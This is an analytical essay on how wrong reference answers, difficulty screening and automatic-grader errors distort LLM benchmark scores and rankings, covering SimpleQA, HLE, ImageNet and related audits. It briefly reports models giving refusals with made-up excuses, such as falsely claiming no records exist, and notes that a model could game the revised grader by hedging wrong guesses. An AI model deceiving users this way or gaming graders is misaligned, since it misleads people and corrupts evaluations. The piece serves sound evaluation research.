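observed gap = (1 − *e*)(*a*₁ − *a*₂) + *e*(*m*₁ − *m*₂).

The first term is the real difference in accuracy, slightly reduced. The second comes entirely from faulty questions and can favour the worse model.

Suppose again that 3% of the questions have wrong reference answers. One model has a true accuracy of 97% and never matches a wrong reference answer, so it scores 0.97 × 0.97, or 94.1%. A second model has a true accuracy of 95.5% but matches 60% of the wrong reference answers. It gets 92.6 points from the sound questions and 1.8 from the faulty ones, so it scores 94.4%, higher than the more accurate model.

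A larger test written in the same way wouldn't help, because the share of faulty questions would stay the same. With enough questions, the wrong ranking would become statistically significant.

A model may match many false reference answers because it learned from the same sources the question writers used. Wikipedia is one of the sources for about 3,500 of SimpleQA's 4,326 questions. Suppose a Wikipedia article gives the wrong birth year for a minor painter. The question writer copies the year, and a model that has learned the article thoroughly repeats it. A model that learned the right year from a museum's catalogue gives the true answer and is marked wrong. SimpleQA's two-website rule helps only if the other site didn't get the year from Wikipedia.

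Cheng and colleagues require every answer in their recall test to have explicit support in Wikipedia, because most models have probably seen its articles during training. This makes the test a better measure of how well a model recalls its training data. But where Wikipedia is wrong, a model gets credit for repeating the error. A model whose training data included the benchmark itself could match nearly all the faulty reference answers, whatever their source.

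### The failures that label noise had hidden

By 2024, some developers had stopped reporting results on GSM8K, a set of school math problems on which the best models scored about 95%. Many people in the field assumed that bad questions caused the remaining errors. Vendrow and colleagues tested this assumption by building "platinum benchmarks", versions of existing tests cleaned until a perfect score should be possible.

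The researchers took 15 benchmarks covering mathematics, logic, tables, reading comprehension, common sense and images, and drew random samples from many of the larger ones. Several leading models answered each question, and the researchers inspected every question that at least one model got wrong. They removed badly written questions and corrected false reference answers. They relabelled the entire image test by hand. This table gives the results for eight of the 15.

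| Benchmark | Questions | Removed | Corrected | Share of marked errors due to faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD2.0 (reading) | 250 | 86 | 4 | 82% |
| HotpotQA (reading) | 250 | 66 | 6 | 91% |
| DROP (reading) | 250 | 41 | 6 | 77% |
| TabFact (tables) | 200 | 27 | 3 | 75% |
| SVAMP (mathematics) | 300 | 27 | 3 | 77% |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 300 | 26 | 1 | 48% |
| Winograd (common sense) | 200 | 5 | 0 | 10% |
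| MMLU high school mathematics | 270 | 2 | 0 | 5% |

The paper's text gives GSM8K's error rate as 5%, but the counts in the table come to 9%. Two of the three logic tests had no faults, probably because a computer program had generated the questions. At the other extreme, the researchers discarded 352 of 600 questions about images, but this overstates the problem because the images came in pairs and the researchers rejected both if either was ambiguous.

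Across the other 14 benchmarks, they removed 310 questions and corrected only 26 reference answers, so badly written questions outnumbered fixable wrong answers by about 12 to one. In one SVAMP problem, a grasshopper jumps two inches farther than the grasshopper, and the model has to work out how far the frog jumped. SQuAD2.0 includes questions that the passage can't answer, to test whether models abstain. Someone made one of these by changing "is" to "isn't" in an existing question, producing "What isn't the gender income inequality in Bahrain?"

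On eight of the 14 benchmarks, faults in the benchmark itself caused more than half of the marked errors. On SVAMP, the average number of errors per model fell from 18.8 to 4.3 after cleaning. But some of the errors were real mistakes by the models. On GSM8K, the average fell only from 10.1 to 5.2, and each of the 24 models tested still made at least one mistake on the 274 remaining questions.

These figures also show that models often match faulty reference answers. GSM8K had 27 faulty questions, but cleaning removed only about five errors per model, so the average model must have given the expected answer to roughly four in five of them. On SVAMP, it did so for about half. One reason may be that the intended meaning is easy to guess, as in the grasshopper problem. Some models may also have seen the questions and answers in training.

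With clean questions, Vendrow and colleagues could look for patterns in the remaining mistakes. One DROP question is which happened second, the Russian blockade of Azov or the Treaty of Constantinople. Several models' responses put the blockade first but still gave it as the answer. To check whether this was a one-off error, the researchers generated 100 similar questions. Three models (Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Small) got more than 85% of them wrong, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

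In another failure, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was asked how many six-seat buses a school needs for 4,422 students. It correctly calculated 737, then added one because the school couldn't hire a fraction of a bus, even though 737 is already a whole number. It made this mistake about 20% of the time when the right answer was a prime number.

Newer models have replaced all of these, so their particular mistakes matter less than how they escaped notice. When a model scores 95%, its few real failures are easy to mistake for bad questions. Nobody inspected the questions where every model agreed with a faulty reference answer, so the true fault rates may be higher than the table shows.

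### Fault rates elsewhere

*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) documented similar problems before chatbots became popular. It examined ten widely used test sets of images, text and audio. An algorithm flagged labels that looked wrong, and five crowd workers checked each flagged example, except in the two largest sets, where only a sample was checked. The estimated error rate averaged at least 3.3% across the ten sets, ranging from 0.15% for handwritten digits to 10% for a collection of quick drawings.

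Their estimate for ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, was about 6%. It rose to nearly 20% when experts also reviewed images that the algorithm had not flagged. In more than half of the faults found in those unflagged images, the photograph fitted two labels equally well, so the estimate depends heavily on whether ambiguity counts as an error. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) reports that the original and corrected labels differ for 8.09% of the 30,908 records in ReImageNet, a relabelled version. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) estimates that about 40% of the labels are wrong in ImageNet-Hard, a collection of difficult images.

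Audits of text benchmarks also report widely varying error rates. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) examined 1,749 items from 14 fact-checking datasets, where a model has to decide whether a document supports a statement. They found 117 wrong labels (6.7%) and 159 ambiguous items (9.1%). In one ambiguous item, the verdict depends on whether the reader knows that the "Red Devils" are Manchester United. The researchers had already discarded about 42% of the statements they had collected, such as "This is not considered overpopulation," because a language model judged them ambiguous or impossible to verify.

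*Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) reports that an automated auditor flagged 279 of 1,047 items (26.6%) in a test of medical calculations as likely errors. Physicians agreed with the auditor in all seven of their reviews at that stage. But seven is a small sample, and an auditor that was right only two-thirds of the time would still get seven agreements in a row about once in 17 attempts. The researchers suggest keeping the unanswerable questions and making abstention the correct response, which would test whether a model declines when it should.

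*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) traced some wrong labels to source datasets whose errors later benchmarks had copied unchanged. Two benchmarks that rank the same model first may therefore share some of the same wrong answers.

### Does noise affect all models equally?

People often defend imperfect benchmarks by saying that every model faces the same faulty questions, so comparisons remain fair even if the scores are too low. This is right if the models match faulty reference answers equally often. The term with *m*₁ − *m*₂ in the formula for the gap is then zero, and with 3% faulty questions, a real gap of five points shrinks to 4.85.

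Wrong reference answers sometimes lower different models' scores by about the same amount. *When Does Better Confidence Improve a Knowledge-Graph Audit?* (2026) compares how well two models, Qwen and GPT-4.1, extract facts from documents. The benchmark counted many facts as wrong that the documents supported but the reference list omitted. Counting them as correct raises the share of right answers from 42% to 54% for Qwen and from 31% to 42% for GPT-4.1, so the gap between the models hardly changes. Language models judged whether the documents supported these facts, and no human checked their verdicts, so the size of the correction is uncertain.

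Northcutt and colleagues provide stronger support for the defence. They compared 34 image models before and after correcting ImageNet's labels, and the models' ranking stayed largely the same.

They then looked only at the images whose labels they had corrected. A large model called NASNet came first when scored on the original, wrong labels, and the much smaller ResNet-18 came last. On the corrected labels, ResNet-18 came first and NASNet came 29th. The researchers suggest that larger models had learned the systematic mistakes of the people who labelled the images.

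The method itself causes part of this reversal. A model that gives one label per image can't match both the wrong label and the corrected one, so a high score on one tends to mean a low score on the other. Also, an image entered this group only if the algorithm, using a ResNet-50's predictions, flagged its label and human checkers preferred the suggested alternative. That favours models similar to ResNet-50, including ResNet-18. Still, the result shows that models can differ a lot in how often they match wrong labels. The reversal didn't change the overall ranking because these images were only about 3% of the test.

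When faults are more common, the ranking can change. Seo and colleagues compared nine models before and after cleaning their fact-checking data. MiniCheck, a small model trained specifically for fact-checking, ranked second before the cleaning with a score of 73.4, ahead of OpenAI's o1 with 72.7. Afterwards, o1 ranked second with 85.4 and MiniCheck fifth with 81.2. On the ambiguous items, MiniCheck had scored 30.9 by the original labels and o1 had scored 9.4.

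The size of the change is open to question, however. Human annotators inspected an item only if at least one of four large language models had disagreed with its label and three further checks by language models had found the reasoning behind the disagreement sound. The procedure could therefore find labels that had lowered large models' scores, but not those that had lowered only MiniCheck's. It also partly explains o1's very low score on the ambiguous items, because it selected items whose labels models similar to o1 had disagreed with. Seo and colleagues left the four models out of the comparison to avoid bias, but two of those models came from OpenAI, as does o1.

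*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* reports a more extreme case among reward models, which score other models' answers during training. One reward model agreed with 78% of the labels that the audit had identified as wrong, while its peers agreed with 38%. The researchers consider this consistent with contamination or excessive tuning to the benchmark. If 12% of a test's questions were faulty, a difference of 40 percentage points in *m* would change the score by 4.8 points.

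Haas and colleagues tested 13 models on the original SimpleQA and a cleaned version. The top five models kept the same order, and only two adjacent pairs swapped places. DeepSeek R1 overtook Claude Opus 4, and o4-mini overtook Claude Sonnet 4. Correcting the reference answers may not have caused these swaps, because the researchers also changed the mix of topics and favoured questions that an earlier Claude model had answered incorrectly.

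The defence is therefore safe when a model's lead is greater than the fault rate, *e*. Since *m*₁ − *m*₂ can't exceed 1, faulty questions can add at most *e* to the lead, so a model with a larger lead must be more accurate on the sound questions, leaving aside chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro's lead of 5.1 points over o3 on the original SimpleQA is large enough if 3% of the questions are faulty. If 12% are faulty, the lead could be spurious, but only if Gemini matched the faulty reference answers more often than o3 by over 40 percentage points.

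Wrong reference answers can also distort a comparison between two versions of the same model. The newer version may match more of them because it has learned more of Wikipedia, including its errors, or has seen the benchmark's questions in training. If 12% of the questions have wrong reference answers, and the older version matches 35% of those answers while the newer one matches 60%, the score rises by three points with no improvement in accuracy on the other questions.

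## How choosing hard questions concentrates bad ones

Designers often make a benchmark hard by testing candidate questions on existing models and keeping the ones the models get wrong. A question with a wrong reference answer easily passes this screen. Suppose an annotator writes that a bridge opened in 1987 when it opened in 1978. Every model may answer 1978, but the screen will mark them all wrong and keep the question. Because the screen removes easy questions with correct reference answers, easy questions with wrong ones make up a larger share of those that remain.

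### The arithmetic of a difficulty screen

Let *e* be the share of candidate questions that are faulty, and *q* the share of sound questions that the screen removes. If the models never match a faulty reference answer, all the faulty questions survive, and their share of the remaining questions is

*e* / (*e* + (1 − *e*)(1 − *q*)).

The table applies this to 1,000 candidate questions, 30 of which are faulty.

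| Sound questions removed (*q*) | Sound questions left | Faulty questions left | Faulty share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 970 | 30 | 3.0% |
| 40% | 582 | 30 | 4.9% |
| 70% | 291 | 30 | 9.3% |
| 90% | 97 | 30 | 23.6% |
| 99% | about 10 | 30 | 76% |

Better models answer more of the sound questions, so screening with them raises *q*. If a designer writes similar questions with the same care every year and screens them against the latest models, the share of faulty questions will rise each time.

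The screening rule matters as much as the models. Suppose three models each answer half of the sound questions correctly, and their successes are independent. If the designer discards only questions that all three answer correctly, *q*, the share of sound questions discarded, is 12.5%, and the faulty share rises from 3% to 3.4%. If the designer keeps only questions that all three get wrong, *q* is 87.5% and the faulty share rises to 19.8%. Real models tend to succeed on the same questions, which brings the two results closer together, but the second rule is still riskier. OpenAI used a mild rule for SimpleQA, keeping a question if at least one of four responses was wrong. Cheng and colleagues began their recall test with questions that reflected the interests of many users and kept only those that remained challenging for models.

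The formula gives the worst case, because models sometimes match faulty reference answers. If the screen removes a share *f* of the faulty questions, the odds that a surviving question is faulty are (1 − *f*)/(1 − *q*) times what they were before. With *q* at 90% and *f* at 35%, the faulty share rises from 3% to 16.7% instead of 23.6%. Questions with plainly false reference answers are the most likely to survive. Faults that rarely stop models from matching the reference answer, such as an obvious typing error in a school maths problem, hardly become more concentrated.

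Designers can check the questions before or after the screen. Suppose the auditors catch four-fifths of the faults and *q* is 90%. Either way, six faulty and 97 sound questions remain from the original 1,000, so the faulty share is 5.8%. Checking after the screen takes less work, because the auditors have 127 questions to check instead of 1,000. An error rate measured before the screen will also understate the rate in the finished benchmark.

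### From 4,326 questions to 1,000

Haas and colleagues selected the questions in SimpleQA Verified for difficulty in several rounds, some before they checked the answers and one afterwards. They report how many questions were left after each step and Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 on them.

| Step | Removed | Left | Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original SimpleQA | – | 4,326 | 55.1% |
| One question per source page | 1,231 | 3,095 | 54.3% |
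| Remove questions with similar meaning | 224 | 2,871 | 54.4% |
| Remove questions with similar wording | 207 | 2,664 | 54.4% |
| Respect publishers' choices | 809 | 1,855 | 55.0% |
| Balance answer types and topics | 637 | 1,218 | 54.0% |
| Reconcile sources, non-numerical answers | 101 | 1,117 | 56.1% |
| Reconcile sources, numerical answers | 44 | 1,073 | 56.5% |
| Replace exact numbers with ranges | 0 | 1,073 | 58.4% |
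| Restore headroom | 73 | 1,000 | 55.6% |

The first three steps dealt with repetition. The worst case is the 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded, but SimpleQA also has eight about the codes of Indian transport offices and seven about which episode of *South Park* something happens in. The researchers suspect that individual annotators wrote many of these sets because of badly designed incentives. A difficulty screen could make this worse, since an annotator who finds a type of question that the models get wrong has a reason to keep writing more of them.

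Haas and colleagues first made sure no two questions shared a reference page. They then compared the questions' embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning, and thinned out groups of overly similar questions. From a group about Colombia, for instance, they kept a question about Tipacoque and dropped others about Motavita and Turbo. Finally, they looked for questions that shared unusual words and reviewed the closest matches by hand.

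The publisher filter removed 30% of the remaining questions for a reason unrelated to their quality. It dropped questions whose source websites had used a robots.txt file to tell Google, OpenAI or Anthropic not to use their pages. This might have favoured models from those companies by removing facts they were less likely to have trained on. Gemini's F1 rose by only 0.6 points, which implies a score of about 53% on the removed questions and 55% on the rest. That difference is small enough to be due to chance.

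Haas and colleagues then balanced the answer types and topics. Dates made up 32.8% of the answers in SimpleQA, which penalised models that are bad at dates, and they reduced this share to 22%.

The researchers checked the answers against the original reference pages and several models with search tools only after these five steps. They removed 145 of the 1,218 questions they checked (12%) for ambiguity or conflicting sources, but these were only 4% of the 3,326 questions removed in total. Most of the reduction from 4,326 questions to 1,000 is therefore not evidence of how many of SimpleQA's reference answers were wrong.

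### How much did the early selection matter?

The researchers had been selecting for difficulty well before this check. When several questions shared a source page, they picked one that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all answered incorrectly, or a random one if there was none. They also favoured hard questions when removing near-duplicates and balancing the topics. These steps would tend to keep questions with wrong reference answers, so the 12% overstates the fault rate in the original set, at least by the same criteria.

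But the selection can't explain the whole gap between 12% and OpenAI's estimate of 3%. If 3% of SimpleQA's original 4,326 questions were faulty, there were about 130 faulty questions. Haas and colleagues removed 145 from a set containing only 28% of the original questions. Even if all 130 had survived to that point, that would have been too few. Either OpenAI's estimate was too low, or Haas and colleagues defined a fault more broadly, or both.

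Gemini's F1 fell by only 1.1 points over the first five steps, which also suggests that the early selection was fairly weak. A strict screen would probably have lowered the score much more. This evidence is indirect, because removing repetitive questions may have raised the score.

### Headroom from easy questions

Cleaning the answers and accepting a range of numbers raised Gemini's F1 by 4.4 points, and removing the 73 questions that all three screening models had answered correctly lowered it by 2.8. These changes nearly cancelled out, and the first and last rows of the table differ by only half a point. Someone who compared only those rows might conclude that the cleaning had made little difference.

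The last step did not give Gemini any more to learn, since it failed about 445 questions both before and after.

Discarding 73 of the 1,073 questions also slightly concentrated any remaining faults. The discarded questions were probably almost all sound, since three models from different companies had matched their reference answers. If 2% of the 1,073 questions were still faulty and none of those were discarded, the faulty share rose to 2.15%. Keeping only the questions that all three models had failed would have raised it more, because that would have removed far more sound questions.

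The paper gives no error rate for the finished benchmark, so the number of faulty questions left is unknown. The researchers removed 145 faulty questions, but it is unclear what share of all the faulty questions they found. If they caught 90%, about 16 remain, or 1.6% of the final set. If they caught 80%, about 36 remain, or 3.6%, which is higher than OpenAI's estimate for the original SimpleQA. These figures ignore reference answers that the researchers corrected instead of removing. Their method finds disagreements between sources, so it would tend to miss an error that every source repeats.

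### Which models the screen puts at a disadvantage

A difficulty screen can also be unfair to the models used in it. Suppose two equally good models each answer 400 of 1,000 questions correctly, and 250 of those are the same questions. If a designer keeps only the 600 questions that the first model failed, that model scores zero, while the second answers 150 of them and scores 25%. The designer has selected for the first model's particular gaps in knowledge as well as for difficulty.

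Something like this may have happened with SimpleQA Verified, although its selection was much milder. Of the 13 models that Haas and colleagues tested, three had a significantly lower F1 on the new set than on the original SimpleQA. GPT-4o, one of the screening models, lost 3.5 points. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 lost 4.0 and 4.4 points, and both are successors to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, another screening model. OpenAI's o4-mini gained 2.9 points, the only significant increase. Sonnet 4 therefore went from 2.6 points ahead of o4-mini to 4.7 points behind.

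The screen may have caused these losses, but this is an inference from the pattern, and the paper does not test it. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the successor to the third screening model, fell by only 1.4 points, which was not significant. The two Claude models declined to answer about two-thirds of the questions, so their F1 could have fallen just because the new mix of topics made them decline more often. That explains GPT-4o's loss poorly, since it declined only 3% of the time.

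Another possible explanation is that the screen puts models that don't reason before answering at a disadvantage. All seven models that gained, significantly or not, normally reason before they answer, and GPT-4o does not. The questions GPT-4o fails may include some that a model can get right by thinking for longer. Gemini 2.5 Flash is an exception, since it also reasons but its score fell. Haas and colleagues could distinguish between these explanations by repeating their procedure, choosing questions at random wherever they had chosen hard ones, and comparing the models' scores on the two sets.

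There is little sign that Google's choices helped its own best model against its closest rival. Gemini 2.5 Pro's lead over GPT-5 shrank from 4.6 points on the original set to 3.3 on the new one. But its lead over Claude Opus 4 grew from 22.8 points to 27.3, and the screen may account for some of that increase. The new set also draws on questions that OpenAI originally selected because GPT-4 models had failed them. Comparisons between companies are therefore less reliable than the error bars alone would indicate.

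### Humanity's Last Exam

The effect of a strict screen is easier to see in Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 very difficult academic questions from the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and Scale AI, a data company. HLE is not purely a factuality benchmark, because it also tests reasoning. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) explain in *Humanity's Last Exam* that contributors had to submit questions that leading models could not answer. About 13,000 of more than 70,000 logged attempts met this requirement and went to human reviewers. The reviewers did not have to verify a question's full solution if that would take more than five minutes.

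The organisers also corrected the question set twice before finalising it in April 2025. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), the benchmark's web page, describes a "bug bounty" that invited the public to report errors. The organisers then removed the questions that people had correctly flagged. They also looked for questions that a model answered correctly with a search engine but not without one, and removed those whose answers were easy to find online.

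The second correction also selects questions by difficulty, so it is likely to concentrate bad ones too. If the reference answer is wrong, a model that searches the web will usually find the true answer and be marked wrong again, so the question stays in the set.

### The FutureHouse audit and the organisers' reply

In July 2025, FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI systems for scientific research, published an audit of HLE's chemistry and biology questions. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that the audit covered the 321 questions without images. An AI agent called Crow searched the scientific literature for evidence about each answer, and independent experts also took part in the evaluation. Peer-reviewed research directly contradicted about 30% of the reference answers and supported about 50%, while the remaining 20% depended on interpretation. The Decoder's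 *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* puts the contradicted share at 29% and adds that FutureHouse released a smaller, vetted set called HLE Bio/Chem Gold.

An answer that contradicts published papers isn't necessarily wrong, since the papers can be mistaken or refer to slightly different conditions. The audit also covered only two subjects, so its 30% figure may not hold for all of HLE.

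The organisers, Phan and colleagues, responded with a lower estimate of expert disagreement, 15.4% across all subjects. For biology, chemistry and health, the rate was 18%, or 25% if one dissenting expert counts as disagreement. They also announced HLE-Rolling, a version they would continue to update.

Much of the gap between 18% and 30% may come from the definitions. The organisers counted questions on which experts disagreed with the stored answer, while FutureHouse counted answers that conflicted with published research. If one expert's disagreement is enough to count a question, the organisers' figure is close to FutureHouse's. Even the organisers' lowest estimate is five times the rate OpenAI reported for SimpleQA.

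Contributors need not have been unusually careless to produce such a rate. If 15.4% of the 13,000 questions that got past the models were faulty, that would be about 2,000 questions, or 3% of the 70,000 attempts. So if the screen let every faulty question through, an ordinary rate of mistakes could have produced the organisers' figure. This calculation is rough, because contributors may have tried several versions of one question, which would inflate the number of attempts. The human reviewers also rejected most of the 13,000, presumably including many faulty ones, so the initial rate was probably above 3%.

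### Repairing the questions

*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang et al., 2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions. Outside experts judged each problem, its answer and its explanation. Several models then attempted the question eight times, to find cases where they consistently disagreed with the reference answer, and internal reviewers made the final decision. They accepted 668 questions unchanged. Two independent teams of experts proposed corrections to the questions that seemed repairable, and a final group chose between the proposals or combined them, which produced 1,143 revised questions. The other 689 remain uncertain.

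The 73% includes many HLE questions that may have had correct answers. The researchers accepted a question only with positive evidence that it was valid, and they put many in the uncertain group because they lacked the expertise to judge them. Many of the revised questions had a fault only in the explanation, which does not affect a model's score.

The scores give a better idea of how many questions had a fault that mattered. Among questions without images, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose by 38.0 points on those with a revised problem or answer and by 10.0 points on the whole set. If its results on the other questions stayed the same, the revised ones must make up about 26% of the set. The same calculation gives about 26% for four other models, 24% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking and 29% for DeepSeek-V3.2.

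The last column of the table contains estimates, based on that share, of how the models did on the questions whose problem and answer Zhai and colleagues did not change.

| Model | Revised questions, before | Revised questions, after | Other questions (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 19% | 49% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20% | 50% | 46% |
| GPT-5.2 | 14% | 52% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 14% | 48% | 36% |
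| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 14% | 48% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 8% | 47% | 31% |
| Grok 4.1 | 8% | 43% | 24% |

Before the repairs, these questions looked much harder than the rest of the exam. Afterwards, they were easier for every model, by 19 points for Grok 4.1. One would expect this if many of them had passed the original screen only because of their faults. If the reference answers had been correct, the screening models might have solved these questions, and the organisers would have rejected them.

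The repair process could have produced some of this pattern. Consistent failure by several models could trigger another review, so low-scoring questions were more likely to end up in the revised group. Models also suggested some of the corrections, and although experts made the final decisions, this may have made the new answers closer to those that models tend to give. The other questions include the uncertain ones, some of which probably still have faults that lower the scores in the last column.

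One correction concerned a patient with complete oculomotor palsy, a paralysis of the nerve that controls most eye movements. The original answer placed the damage in the reticular formation, a network of neurons in the brainstem. The experts changed it to the midbrain, which contains the nuclei of that nerve. A model with a sound knowledge of anatomy would have been marked wrong on the original question, which would have made the question look difficult.

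A model's confidence may help distinguish hard questions from faulty ones. Zhai and colleagues found that GPT-5.2's calibration error, the gap between its stated confidence and its actual accuracy, fell from 63 to 28 on the revised questions. Before the repairs, the model was often confident in answers that the benchmark counted as wrong. Repairing faulty problem statements raised the models' average confidence by 1.8 to 11.1 points. Confident disagreement with a reference answer is therefore a reason to check the question, though models can also be confidently wrong about questions that are simply hard.

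On the whole question set, the repairs left the seven models in the table in the same order, except that Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen3-Max-Thinking were no longer tied. The researchers work for Alibaba, which makes Qwen, but Qwen3-Max-Thinking gained less than most of its competitors. The repairs did change the gaps between models; Gemini 3 Pro's lead over GPT-5.2, for example, fell from 7.1 points to 4.9, so faulty questions had accounted for almost a third of it.

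## Errors made by the automatic grader

An automatic grader can mark a correct answer wrong even when the reference answer is correct. One question in SimpleQA Verified asks who was governor of Assam from 16 February to 27 May 1949, and the reference answer is Sri Prakasa. One model gave that name and added that he stayed in office until May 1950. The answer is correct, but the original SimpleQA grader, a language model following written instructions, gave it different grades on different runs.

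A reviewer can find a wrong grade just by comparing the response with the reference answer, but has to look up the fact to find a wrong reference answer. Wrong grades are also easier to fix, because a developer can regrade stored responses without running the tested models again.

### Grading the same response ten times

Haas and colleagues collected responses to SimpleQA Verified from several models and ran the original grader on each response ten times, at an unusually high temperature of 2.0. They then read the responses with the most conflicting grades and found that four kinds of response kept recurring.

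| Type of response | Question | Reference answer | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra information, or a correction to the question | Governor of Assam in early 1949 | Sri Prakasa | Sri Prakasa, with his full term of office |
| Roughly right number | Stars per hour that Annie Jump Cannon could classify by 1913 | 200 | Three a minute, or 180 an hour |
| Claim that the information is missing or hard to find | Full name of the Colombian footballer Juan Guzmán, born in 1988 | Juan Pablo Guzmán Perdomo | No such player in the databases available |
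| Hedge or soft refusal | Years that Burt spent in his department in the series *Severance* | 7 | No exact number, but a long time |

In the first two types, the grades differed on whether the answer was correct, and in the other two, they differed on whether the model had attempted an answer.

This test saves a lot of reading, but it only finds responses that the grader grades inconsistently, so it misses errors that the grader makes every time. It also doesn't give an error rate, because the high temperature exaggerates the inconsistency and the researchers read only the worst cases. Anyone repeating the test should check that each of the ten grades is newly generated. Anand (2026) reports in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, a large study of automatic graders, that 99.8% of repeated requests at first returned a stored copy of an earlier response, which would have made every grader look perfectly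 consistent.

### Repairing the instructions

Haas and colleagues made three changes. First, they told the grader to accept any number within the ranges they had added to the reference answers. Of 201 numeric questions, 96 have a margin of error, 89 still require an exact match, and 16 are codes or errors. The ranges don't always help the model, since 180 stars an hour would still be wrong with a 1% margin, but the grader no longer has to decide how close an answer must be.

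The second change covers extra information and hedging. The grader now considers only the part of a response that directly answers the question. For example, if the question asks for the names of Barack Obama's children, a response still gets the point if it gives Malia and Sasha as the answer most people would give but adds that the model isn't sure. A response that lists several candidates without settling on one counts as "not attempted", which stops models from gaining points by listing guesses.

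Finally, the researchers added more examples of refusals, so that the grader would recognise different ways of declining to answer.

The new grader still makes some odd distinctions. If the accepted range is 118,000 to 122,000, it marks "100k" as incorrect but "around 100k" as not attempted. Since F1 penalises wrong answers more than abstentions, a model can improve its score by adding "around" to its wrong guesses. The paper doesn't report how often the old or the new grader agrees with a human, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

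### A stricter rule for refusals

Ko, Chae and colleagues (2025) used Google's revised instructions to grade answers to *KoSimpleQA*, a benchmark of 938 questions about Korean culture. They found that the grader still classed too many bad answers as "not attempted", so they told it to mark as incorrect any gibberish, irrelevant answer or refusal with an invented excuse. For example, when asked who was the first non-Italian to receive the International Puccini Award (the soprano Sumi Jo), a model replied that it was hard to give the name because there were no clear records. Records do exist, so the excuse is false.

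That argument is reasonable, but Google's instructions support the opposite conclusion. Haas and colleagues added their examples so that the grader would consistently treat different styles of refusal as "not attempted". The response about Juan Guzmán could therefore get different grades on the two benchmarks. KoSimpleQA's own instructions are not fully consistent either. The grader is supposed to mark speculative responses as incorrect, but the instructions keep the example in which a model offers three pairs of names and is graded "not attempted".

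The stricter rule can lower a model's score even if the model hasn't changed. For example, gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52% of SimpleQA questions. If a quarter of those abstentions came with an invented excuse, that would be 13% of all questions.

| Per 100 questions | Original rule | Stricter rule |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 22 | 22 |
| Incorrect | 26 | 39 |
| Not attempted | 52 | 39 |
| Accuracy | 22% | 22% |
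| Accuracy when attempted | 45.8% | 36.1% |
| F1 | 29.7% | 27.3% |
| Correct minus incorrect | −4 | −17 |

The older o4-mini abstained on only one question in 100, so the rule would hardly affect it. Its F1 deficit would shrink from 5.6 points to about 3.2.

Ko and colleagues don't publish scores under both rules, but we can roughly estimate the difference for one model, HCX SEED 14B Think. The grader agreed with human experts on whether a response was incorrect or not attempted 75.27% of the time before the change and 97.58% afterwards. If these figures cover all the responses that weren't correct, and if the improvement came entirely from counting refusals as errors, the new rule reclassified about 15% of the model's responses. The model's F1 of 34.3% would then have been about 37% under the old rule. The agreement figures come only from this model, which is made by Naver, where most of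 the researchers work, so the grader may be less accurate on other models.

### Correcting a score for known errors

If we know how often a grader makes mistakes, we can estimate the score that a perfect grader would have given. Two numbers are enough when each response is either right or not. Sensitivity is the share of right answers that the grader marks as correct, and specificity is the share of other responses that it marks as not correct. (For accuracy, SimpleQA's "incorrect" and "not attempted" both count as not correct. Correcting F1 would require the error rates between all three grades.) The observed score combines right answers that the grader accepted and wrong ones that it let through:

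observed = true × sensitivity + (1 − true) × (1 − specificity).

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for using an imperfect test to estimate how common a condition is. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for automatic graders, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it in the same way. The formula fails if the grader's sensitivity and specificity add up to exactly 1, because such a grader accepts right and wrong answers equally often and its marks contain no information about which answers are right.

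For a grader with a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 95%, the correction works out as follows.

| Observed score | Corrected score |
|---|---|
| 20% | 16.3% |
| 40% | 38.0% |
| 60% | 59.8% |
| 80% | 81.5% |
| 94% | 96.7% |

The observed score is too high below 62.5%, where the grader accepts more wrong answers than it rejects right ones, and too low above 62.5%. At 60%, the two kinds of error almost cancel out, and a developer could safely ignore them. At 94%, nearly half of the marked errors are right answers that the grader rejected. A perfect model would score only 97%, so grading errors lower the maximum score, as wrong reference answers do.

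To estimate the grader's two error rates, people have to mark some responses by hand, which adds uncertainty to the corrected score. Suppose they mark 100 right and 100 wrong responses, and the model scores 94% on 1,000 questions. The standard error is 0.75 points for the raw score but 2.0 points for the corrected one. Most of the added uncertainty comes from the estimate of sensitivity, because nearly all the model's answers are right. Marking 180 right and 20 wrong responses instead lowers the corrected score's standard error to 1.6 points. Lee and colleagues propose first marking about ten responses of each kind and using the results to choose the split.

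### When the grader treats models differently

A developer might estimate the grader's error rates once and use them to correct every model's score. Lee and colleagues show that this correction still works when the hand-marked responses differ from the test responses, for example in the share that are right, but only if the grader's verdict depends on whether an answer is right and not on how the model phrases it.

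Suppose model A gives short answers and has a true accuracy of 60%. With the error rates above, the grader gives it a score of 60.2%. Model B has a true accuracy of 59%, but it writes long, confident answers, and the grader catches only 90% of its errors instead of 95%. B therefore scores 61.3%, higher than A. Correcting both scores with A's error rates gives 60.0% for A and 61.2% for B. B's false lead grows from 1.1 points to 1.2 because the formula divides the difference between the scores by 0.92.

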